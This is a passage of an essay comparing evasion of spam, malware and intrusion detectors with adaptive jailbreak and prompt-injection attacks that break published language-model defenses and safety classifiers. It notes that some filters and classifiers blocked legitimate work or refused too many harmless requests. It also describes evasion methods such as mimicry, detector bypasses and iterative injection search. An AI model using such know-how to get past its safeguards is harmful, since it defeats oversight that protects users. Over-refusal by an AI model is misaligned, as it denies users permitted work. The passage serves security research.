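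Removing old rules is also risky. In 2010 the newest filter release was best at recognizing about 60% of spam, but older releases were better at recognizing the rest. Some senders were probably still using old bulk-mail software. Guerra and colleagues also saw signs that spammers were returning to a type of spam that the 2007 release had detected better than its successor. They suggest running old and new filters together, because a filter developed only against the latest tricks may let older ones work again.

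### A vulnerability record for a learned filter

The public catalog of software flaws includes an entry, CVE-2019-20634, for Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product with a learned email filter that wrote its scores into email headers. According to the entry, someone who collected these scores could train a copycat model, study it to see which features led to favorable scores, and then write malicious emails that the real product would score favorably.

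A vendor can stop this leak by removing the scores from the headers, and customers can confirm the change by looking at an email. But the classifier itself stays the same, so anyone who has already copied it can use the copy until retraining makes it out of date. Other attackers can still see which messages arrive, which is all the feedback that Lowd and Meek's attacker needed.

The vendor could therefore truthfully call the leak of scores resolved. It would need much stronger evidence to say the same of the underlying weakness, which is that attackers can find wording the filter rates too favorably. The entry lists the product as affected through September 8, 2019, but a customer can't tell from that date what changed afterward, if anything did.

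### Why email stayed usable

Large providers could retrain constantly because their users kept supplying new examples. The Hotmail volunteers whose labels Lowd and Meek used were part of such a system. A trick that worked on millions of people would soon turn up in the training data.

Providers also stopped relying on the words alone. Nick Feamster, then at Georgia Tech, argued in a 2006 university news release that "content filters are fighting a losing battle" because spammers can change their text more easily than developers can build filters. He wanted to use network properties that spammers would find harder to change. In *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster analyzed more than 10 million spam messages received at one collection point over 18 months. Most came from a few ranges of internet addresses, although many hijacked computers sent only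 a little spam before stopping. A list of individual addresses therefore goes out of date quickly, but the reputation of a whole range can stay useful for longer.

Ouyang, Ray and colleagues describe a filter as a series of layers that starts with sender blacklists and network traffic checks that require little computation, and examines the message text last. Any layer can reject a message if its confidence is high enough. The filter may therefore reject a perfectly worded spam message before examining its text.

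Authentication makes sender reputation more reliable. The owner of an internet domain can publish a list of servers allowed to send its mail or add a digital signature to each message, and the receiving server checks these. This makes it harder for spammers to exploit the good reputation of a bank or an employer, but they can still authenticate domains of their own, so a message with a valid signature may still be spam. Google said in 2023 that after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication, the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%.

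Spammers also need a way to get paid. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed links from spam to online shops, bought goods there and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked web address cheaply, but finding another bank willing to process payments is much harder. The study identified this weak point but didn't measure how much spam would disappear if banks and card companies acted on it.

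None of this ended spam. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.5 million spam messages from a fifteen-year period and concluded that the spam business had become more erratic but was not dying. In October 2023, Google said that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. These are Google's own measurements, and a provider can count only the missed messages it learns about, for instance from user reports.

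### Why the same block rate is worth less against jailbreaks

Spam filtering has achieved technique fixes, which developers must keep renewing, and a cost fix for much bulk advertising. Suppose sending a message costs a thousandth of a cent, and each delivered message earns a hundredth of a cent on average. Without a filter, the spammer earns ten times what they spend. If a filter blocks 99.9% of messages, each delivery takes a thousand attempts on average and costs a full cent, a hundred times what it earns.

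Suppose an attacker wants a single dangerous answer from a language model. The answer is worth $1,000 to them, and each attempt takes ten cents' worth of effort. If the filter has the same 99.9% block rate and attempts succeed independently, the answer costs $100 on average, so the attack is still well worth making. Unlike the spammer, this attacker can stop after one success.

The consequences of a defender's mistakes differ just as much. Dalvi and colleagues call a single missed spam "a relatively insignificant event", and in their experiments they penalized the filter 10 to 1,000 times as heavily for blocking a legitimate message as for missing a spam. That makes sense when the recipient can delete an unwanted advertisement in a second. A developer would want to reverse those penalties for requests that could help someone build a weapon.

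Some malicious email resembles attacks on AI systems more closely than advertising spam does. A single convincing message to an accounts department can lead to a large fraudulent payment, and a single emailed prompt injection can do as much damage. A high average block rate is therefore much less reassuring for these attacks than for advertisements.

AI developers also get less help from their users. Spam usually annoys the people who receive it, and they may report it, which gives the provider a new training example. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a model wanted that answer and has good reason to keep the method secret.

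## What happened to malware and intrusion detectors

Malware authors have more freedom to disguise their work than spammers do, because a malicious program only has to run, while an advertisement has to stay readable. Malware detectors look for these programs by examining files, and intrusion detectors watch network traffic or running programs for signs of an attack. Both began with hand-written signatures, and researchers later built learned versions.

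### Signatures and repacked files

An antivirus signature is a sequence of bytes that analysts have found in a malicious file and don't expect in a harmless one. A scanner searches each new file for every signature on its list. This is fast and causes few false positives, but it detects only malware that contains the same bytes.

Attackers can change a file's bytes by packing it. A packer encrypts the program and attaches a short routine that decrypts it at launch. Suppose a scanner looks for the bytes 10 20 30, and the packer adds 1 to each. The file now contains 11 21 31, and the attached routine subtracts 1 from each byte before the program starts. If analysts write a signature for 11 21 31, the attacker packs the program again with a different number. A tool can do this automatically for every copy without changing what the program does.

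A scanner could look for the decrypting routine, which can't itself be encrypted. But *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, explains that attackers vary the routine too, by swapping instructions for equivalent ones. Some part of an attack may have to stay the same, but if that part is short and also occurs in normal traffic, a signature for it will cause too many false positives.

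Slides by the computer scientist Evangelos Markatos list the moves that followed. Defenders went from matching fixed strings to matching flexible patterns, then to analyzing the code's structure, and then to emulation, which runs suspicious code in a simulated computer. Attackers went from plain code to disguised code, then to code that decrypts itself, and then to code that rewrites itself as it runs.

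Fred Cohen proved that no detector can be right about every program, but learned detectors seemed promising because they might recognize a new file by its general resemblance to known malware. Researchers trained these detectors on features such as the system functions a program calls, which repacking alone doesn't necessarily change.

### Scores that depended on knowing the future

Published results for Android malware classifiers looked excellent, with F1 scores as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged apps that really are malware, with recall (R), the share of all malware that the classifier flags. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that the way researchers commonly tested classifiers had inflated these scores.

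Many studies tested classifiers with cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle their apps, split them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This gives a classifier two advantages it lacks in real use. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so after shuffling, nearly every family in the test also has members in the training data. The training data also include apps newer than the ones in the test.

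To measure the difference, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malware, close to their estimate for Android as a whole. They tested two well-known classifiers, DREBIN, which uses individual features of an app's code, and MaMaDroid, which uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another.

| Classifier | F1, shuffled data | F1, trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
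|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

A third classifier, which applied deep learning to DREBIN's features, scored 0.64 in the time-ordered test.

Testing on malware newer than the training data can still inflate a classifier's score if the harmless apps come from a different period than the malware. The classifier can then learn to recognize an app's age, for instance from functions that Android introduced later. In a test with this flaw, DREBIN scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, still far above their realistic scores.

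The time-ordered figures summarize 24 monthly scores through a measure called area under time, or AUT:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, N is the number of months, and the sum runs from month 1 to month N − 1. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in its first four months. The averages of neighboring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so its AUT is their mean, 0.70. A classifier that made no errors would have an AUT of 1.

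A classifier that scored 0.70 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, so AUT doesn't show whether a detector is getting worse, which can matter when choosing between two detectors. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning classifier for the first few months but worse over the full two years, so an operator who retrained often might reasonably have preferred DREBIN.

DREBIN's low score came mostly from missed malware. Over the two years it missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Its average recall was 0.48, so it caught about half the malware in a typical month.

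This kind of decline, in which a trained detector gets worse as its inputs come to differ from its training data, is called concept drift. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from attackers trying to evade detection, since ordinary apps and Android itself also changed. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of concept drift. An attacker who studied one of these classifiers could presumably make it fail sooner than it did in the experiment.

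### What retraining costs

Retraining recovered much of the loss, but somebody has to label the new examples. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the classifier every month under several labeling budgets. For the smaller budgets, they labeled the apps the classifier was least certain about. The table converts labels into days of work using an estimate they cite, that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand.

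| Share of new apps labeled | Labels over two years | Days of labeling | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first nine days of labeling gave DREBIN more than half of the improvement it got from 900 days. An average company would need longer than the two years of the test to label everything, and doing so brought almost no benefit over labeling a quarter. Even with everything labeled, neither classifier got back to its score on shuffled data. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise concludes that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

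Pendlebury and colleagues also had the classifiers set aside apps with uncertain classifications for a person to inspect. DREBIN's AUT rose to 0.72, with 10,283 apps in quarantine. MaMaDroid's fell to 0.28, so a classifier's uncertainty doesn't always predict its mistakes. Choosing the least certain apps for labeling has a similar weakness, because an adaptive attacker can avoid selection by getting a file rated as clearly harmless.

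### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber got a commercial antivirus product to rate malware as clearly harmless. The product, from BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that they studied the model and found that text typical of one harmless program had a very large effect on the score. When they added such text to the end of malicious files, the files still ran as before, and one hacking tool's score rose from −852 to 999.

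The method worked on all ten malware types in a list of the most common for May 2019, and on 88.54% of a set of 384 malicious files. Cylance reported that the method worked 50% of the time in the company's own tests. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, concludes that attackers would need little effort at either rate. They also wouldn't need to understand the model, because the researchers had already done that work. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers took about a week to do the analysis, develop the bypass and write the blog post.

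The weakness may have come from an effort to reduce false positives. The product had a separate list of exceptions for particular programs, and the researchers suspected that Cylance had also retrained the main model to treat those programs as harmless. They couldn't confirm this from outside. If they were right, the model had learned to treat text from a harmless program as a sign that a file was safe, even though anyone could copy that text into a harmful one.

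Three days after Skylight Cyber published its findings, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and announced that it had resolved the issue for files scored in the cloud. It said an update for customers' computers would follow within days. To fix the flaw, Cylance added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In a statement for the vulnerability notice, the company called the flaw "fully remediated".

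The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight Cyber had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this prediction on attacks against neural networks in other fields, such as facial recognition, and acknowledged in the notice that it knew of no public evidence on whether files were as easy to manipulate. It advised customers to use other protections as well as the patch.

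On that assessment, Cylance had fixed the specific bypass and had probably made the next one harder, but "fully remediated" suggests much more. Even the specific fix was slow to reach every product. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told Skylight that the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not check.

The researchers didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability, so they didn't contact Cylance before publishing. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticized them for that decision. Their view is understandable, since the software had scored the files as its developers had trained it to. For customers, though, the bypass let malware through just as an ordinary flaw would have.

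### When the monitor and the target read different messages

Network intrusion detectors had a problem that better signatures couldn't solve. A typical detector copies packets (the small pieces computers split messages into) as they cross the network and searches them for signatures. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, showed that an attacker could make the detector read a different message from the one the target computer received.

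For example, a detector might look for "phf", the name of a program that attackers exploited on web servers. An attacker sends the letters in separate packets and adds a packet containing "X", damaged in a way that the server checks for but the detector doesn't. The detector reads "phXf" and finds no match, while the server discards the damaged packet and reads "phf". Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In the opposite case, which they called evasion, the server accepts a packet that the detector discards.

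They tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found all of them vulnerable to both methods. An attacker could also overload a detector until it stopped working. The traffic would still reach its targets, because the detector only received copies of it.

A more careful detector would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an attacker sends two packets labeled as the same part of a message, one harmless and one malicious. Some operating systems keep the first version and others keep the second, so the detector would have to account for which one each target keeps. It would also have to work out whether each packet reaches the target, since packets expire after a set number of hops between network devices. Ptacek and Newsham point out that a computer may also drop a packet because it has run out of memory, which the detector cannot easily determine.

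Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed changing the traffic instead. Their normalizer sits in the path of incoming packets and rewrites them so that they can be interpreted in only one way. If two packets contain different data for the same part of a message, the normalizer can replace the second version with the first. The detector and the target then receive the same data, whichever version the target would otherwise have used.

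The normalizer doesn't have to recognize an attack to do this. Its designers went through the packet format field by field, asking how different computers might interpret each value. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists more than 70 normalizations, including changes to fields that no known attack used, so the normalizer could stop some attacks that hadn't been invented yet.

Normalization is close to a class fix because, like the parameterized query, it removes the ambiguity an attack depends on. But the paper describes one ambiguity in TCP, the protocol that puts packets in order, that normalization can't resolve. The normalizer also works only on the lower layers of network communication, so an application can still parse a message differently from the detector.

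Normalization has drawbacks, too. The normalizer can raise packets' remaining number of hops so they don't expire between the detector and the target, but this interferes with traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. The normalizer also has to store unfinished messages, and attackers can try to fill its memory with them. Speed was less of an obstacle. A test version processed 100,000 packets a second, which suggested that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a fast connection of the time.

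### Attacks that imitate normal behavior

A signature describes known attacks, so it can't match an attack that looks entirely new. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags activity that differs from it. Attackers can respond by making an attack look normal.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) tried this against pH, a detector that monitors a program's system calls (its requests to the operating system). During training, pH records short sequences of calls the program makes in normal use. It later counts how often the program makes a sequence not in that record.

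A simpler detector that looks at pairs of consecutive calls shows how the attack works. Suppose that during training a program makes only this sequence of calls: open, read, write, close, open, read, close. An attacker who has taken control of the program wants to open a file and write to it. The pair "open, write" never occurred in training, so it would cause an alarm. The attacker therefore inserts a read between the two calls and ignores its result. "Open, read" and "read, write" both occurred in training, so the detector raises no alarm.

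Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of file downloads from a server and took an existing attack that pH detected. Their first search for a disguised version failed because the attack needed three types of call that they couldn't reach through normal sequences. They then changed the attack to add a secret administrator account directly instead of opening an interactive session. The new version needed only eight calls, and their search program surrounded these with more than 100 harmless ones. Once they had built the program, finding a sequence that would cause no alarms took a few hours.

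Wagner and Soto checked the attack sequence with a related, stricter detector, using their existing record of normal behavior, but didn't run the finished attack against a protected server. They tested only one attack on one server program, so the result shows that mimicry is possible but not how often it would succeed. The failed first search suggests that a precise record of normal behavior can rule out some attacks, which is encouraging for defenders. Wagner and Soto recommended recording more about each call, such as which file a program opens. Most detectors of the time ignored these details, so they couldn't distinguish opening the password file from opening any other file.

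Fogla and colleagues applied the same idea to network traffic. They targeted PAYL, which learned how often each byte value appears in normal packets. Packed code usually contains unusual bytes, so PAYL could detect it even when no signature matched. Fogla and colleagues replaced the attack's bytes with ones common in normal traffic, then added padding until the frequencies matched. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, they first confirmed that PAYL detected ordinary disguised attacks, then showed that the versions altered to match normal traffic could get past it.

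The attacker needs to know roughly what normal traffic looks like. Fogla and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled a computer that communicated with the target and could observe that traffic. They also noted that other detectors, such as those that look for executable code in a message, might still catch the attack. PAYL and Cylance's model were both vulnerable because each measured something the attacker could change without affecting what the attack did.

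### Too many false alarms

Even if nobody tries to evade it, an intrusion detector may produce too many false alarms to be useful. Like the safety classifiers described earlier, it meets far more harmless inputs than attacks. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how severe the effect can be with a medical example. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is sick is therefore

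99/(99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

If one network event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with the same accuracy will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Catching every attack would hardly help, because the detector already catches 99 of every 100. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag only about one harmless event in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before. This is why Axelsson calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor.

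Ignoring this effect also distorted malware research. Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on data that were 90% malware and tested it on later apps. It scored 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware, but 0.30 when a realistic 10% were. It caught the same share of malware in both tests, but the second contained far more harmless apps for it to flag by mistake.

Operators can reduce false alarms by making a detector tolerate more unusual behavior, but this also makes mimicry attacks easier. For instance, pH allows a few unfamiliar sequences before it raises an alarm. Wagner and Soto's attack didn't need this allowance, but a less careful attacker could use it.

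By 2010, researchers had published many learned detectors for network attacks, but few organizations were using them. Sommer and Paxson gave several reasons that year in *Outside the Closed World*. Machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. Spam filtering is easier because developers have plenty of examples of both spam and legitimate mail. Normal network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common and mostly harmless, and analysts lose time working out whether each one reported is an attack. Realistic test data were hard to obtain, and attackers would adapt to the detectors.

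Stanford University lecture slides on the paper advise developers to give a detector a narrower task and to learn what it can and can't detect, and why. They also suggest using machine learning to find useful features and building an ordinary detector from them. Operators could read and check such a detector, although an attacker could still imitate whatever it treats as normal.

### Why some repairs lasted longer

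Defenses lasted only briefly when attackers could change their methods with less effort than defenders needed to respond. Repacking needs no new idea for each file, so one packing tool can make any number of signatures useless. The Cylance bypass took skilled people about a week to develop, but afterward anyone could apply it to other malware in moments.

Defenders can shorten the time a new attack method works by updating quickly. Axelsson notes that signature databases need frequent updates, and the Android tests show that a few hundred well-chosen labels can help a learned detector considerably. But Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus products' verdicts on a new file take about a year to stabilize, so a defender who retrains every month must train partly on labels that may be wrong.

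The normalizer avoids this race for the ambiguities it covers. It needs no examples of attacks, and it has to change only when network protocols or the ways computers interpret them change. This works because a packet has a limited number of fields, and published standards define most of their permitted values. No comparable standard separates malicious programs from harmless ones. Normalization helps the detector read a message correctly, but the detector still has to recognize the attack, and an attacker can still change the attack so that no signature matches.

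## How language-model defenses fare against attackers who adapt

Researchers encountered this problem in image classifiers before language models. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples, and they have spent more than a decade proposing defenses against them and breaking each other's defenses.

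Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors for altered images and got past all ten. Two of the detectors caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about them. Attacks designed to fool both the detector and the classifier succeeded every time, and altered the digits only about 10% more than the earlier attacks.

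*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. Seven of the defenses stopped the standard attack by making the gradient useless, but they left the classifier's weaknesses in place. Athalye and colleagues found those weaknesses by estimating the gradient in other ways, and they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the attacks didn't contradict the developers' claims for the better one.

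By 2020 nearly all developers of such defenses tested them against adaptive attacks, which almost none had done in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defenses they selected, with simpler attacks than the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defense without adapting it to their own. A developer's failure to break their own defense is therefore weak evidence that nobody else can break it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no image defense yet offers a satisfactory combination of scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

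### Twelve published defenses for language models

Research on language models largely went back to static tests, or to general-purpose attacks not adjusted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations attacked 12 published defenses with methods adjusted to each one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

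| Type | Defenses | How they work | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text in the prompt marks what to trust, repeats the user's request or helps the model resist attacks. | 95% or more for each |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks. | 100%, 100% and 96% |
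| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier looks for attacks. | 90%, 94%, 71% and 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | The system runs a hidden check that attackers presumably don't know about. | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Publishing the design of a hidden check therefore removes much of the protection it still provided.

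All the attacks repeat a cycle of proposing wordings, trying them, and revising the most promising. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways. The first used gradients, as attacks on images do, but gradients are unreliable for text, and the team used them against only one defense. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wordings that came closer to success. The third was a search method in which a language model received earlier attempts with their scores and wrote better ones, and the fourth relied on people.

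The search program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario but rarely needed that many. Where it succeeded, the first success typically came after 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and the defense.

For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an agent would come across during its work, and watched its reasoning and actions as it responded. They didn't know which defense, if any, was in place. For every challenge, at least one contestant succeeded. Both people and the search program attacked 29 of the scenarios. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, the best individual in 75%, and the program in 69%.

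Most individual submissions failed, however. Only 0.4% of submissions worked against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the defense was strong, although someone had beaten it.

### What the attackers were allowed to know

Some of these attackers had information that someone attacking a commercial product would rarely see. The gradient method requires access to the model's internals, the reinforcement-learning method used the probabilities the model gave to particular words, and the search program received the filters' confidence scores. A commercial provider might also ban the account long before the eight-hundredth attempt.

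Nasr and colleagues also put no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defense at all, not how hard it would be. Their results show that the near-zero attack success rates were not a valid measure of security. They are much weaker evidence about whether a defense makes attacks harder, although a few dozen attempts is clearly not much work for an attacker.

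The choice of model also mattered. The table shows the search program's results against agents built on two models, and how many ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
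| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted attacks almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, the most effective defense tested on that model. PIGuard also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed, so some of its apparent strength came from blocking legitimate work.

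Spotlighting gave some protection, reducing the adaptive search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe, though, that a larger search would also reach a high rate against that model. The static test was badly misleading, because the standard fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time.

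Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had earlier broken eight defenses against prompt injection in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each. One detector caught 61% of the original injections. After the researchers optimized the text to fool both the detector and the agent, the detector caught 1% of injections aimed at one agent and 10% of those aimed at the other.

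Zhan and colleagues tested two agents built on small open models and gave the attacker full access to each agent and its defenses, so their results are a poor guide to what an outsider could do to a large commercial system. They still show that an agent can have a serious weakness even when the measured attack success rate is low. Against one of the agents, the original injections succeeded only 9% of the time with no defense, but optimized injections succeeded more than half the time with defenses in place.

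Neither study provides much evidence about defenses that limit an agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that commit the agent to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the test attacks could not have worked against them.

### How much attackers gain by learning

An adaptive attacker makes more attempts than a static test does, so some of the extra successes could come from persistence alone. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated persistence from learning. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack and defend in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts in each contest. The attacker remembered everything, while the defender started afresh each time.

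| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the contests ended. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, Jain and colleagues removed the attacker's memory but let it make the same number of attempts. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's responses, and none of 36 when it could not, so its wins in these scenarios depended on learning.

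Giving the defender a memory of earlier attempts also reduced the attacker's success rate, from 57% to 31% with the attacker's instructions unchanged. In practice, an attacker can often avoid this by opening a new session, unless the provider links the sessions to one account.

As a simple repair, Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph instructing the defender to trust its original task over later text that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270, but the effect on the same agent depended on the type of manipulation. When the attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score, successes fell from 13 to 0 out of 45. When the defender had to protect a password, they stayed at 18 out of 45.

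Another result from Jain and colleagues shows why a developer needs several runs to confirm an instance fix. They replayed each of 62 successful attacks three times against its original target model, and about a third of the replays failed even though nobody had fixed the model.

### The gap between static and adaptive tests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven published defenses, including several that Nasr and colleagues had broken. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best static attack against each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

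These figures may overstate the gap because the two kinds of attack were run on different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones on only 40 in which the model was already vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have been too expensive.

Their explanation for the gap is still convincing. The defenses classify text by whether it looks like an attack, and an attacker can change how the text looks without changing its instructions. He and colleagues therefore trained a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it. The result is promising, but the defense's developers ran the tests themselves, as did the developers of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues later broke.

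In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) found that defenses against jailbreaks could fail almost completely once the attacker adapted. They tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules relevant to each request. On the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 26% to 3%. The next table shows the results for two automated attacks that revise their prompts after each response.

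| Adaptive attack | No added defense | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% |

AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded much less often against newer open models, with rates of 30% against GLM-5.2 and 19% against Kimi K3. Even with no added defense, both models resisted this attack better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with either filter, so a developer may gain more from a more resistant model than from adding a filter to a weak one.

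Le and colleagues also built a defense that changes during use. After each conversation, a judging model checks whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a new rule and gives it to the agent in similar cases later. The defense reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 18% and X-Teaming's to 8%.

The method resembles the constant retraining of spam filters, with the judge taking the place of users who report spam. But the system can learn only from failures that the judge detects. In these experiments the judge and the agent used the same underlying model, so an attack that works on the agent may well work on the judge too.

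### Anthropic's classifiers under long attack

Defenses that companies have deployed and kept improving have a better record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers that Anthropic trains from written rules. Anthropic offered outside testers a reward for a single jailbreak that would make a Claude model guarded by these classifiers answer all ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and did not find one.

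That prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. A revised version refused far fewer but added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration for a week and challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got answers to all eight, one of them by using a universal jailbreak.

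The prototype's clean record therefore didn't carry over to a usable version. The lower refusal rate may not be the only reason, since the public test also had more participants. Still, finding one universal jailbreak took thousands of hours of work, which is far more effort than a few dozen automated attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues then built the January 2026 system with its exchange classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic can't have achieved this just by lowering the threshold for refusal, because the new system refused far less real traffic than its predecessor. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and FAR.AI also attacked various versions, which makes the results more credible than those of a purely internal test, although Anthropic published them.

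The classifiers concentrate on a few very dangerous subjects, and testers looked mainly for universal jailbreaks. An attacker who needs the answer to only one question has an easier task. The results so far also don't show that the classifiers would withstand another thousand hours of attacks by more skilled people.

### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute has measured how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work with leading developers, Davies counts only jailbreaks that consistently produce harmful and accurate information.

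The institute's team broke every system it tested, but some took much longer than others. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies also reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

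Models did not become much harder to break just by becoming more capable. Across the models tested, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards. The difference between biology and other subjects fits that explanation.

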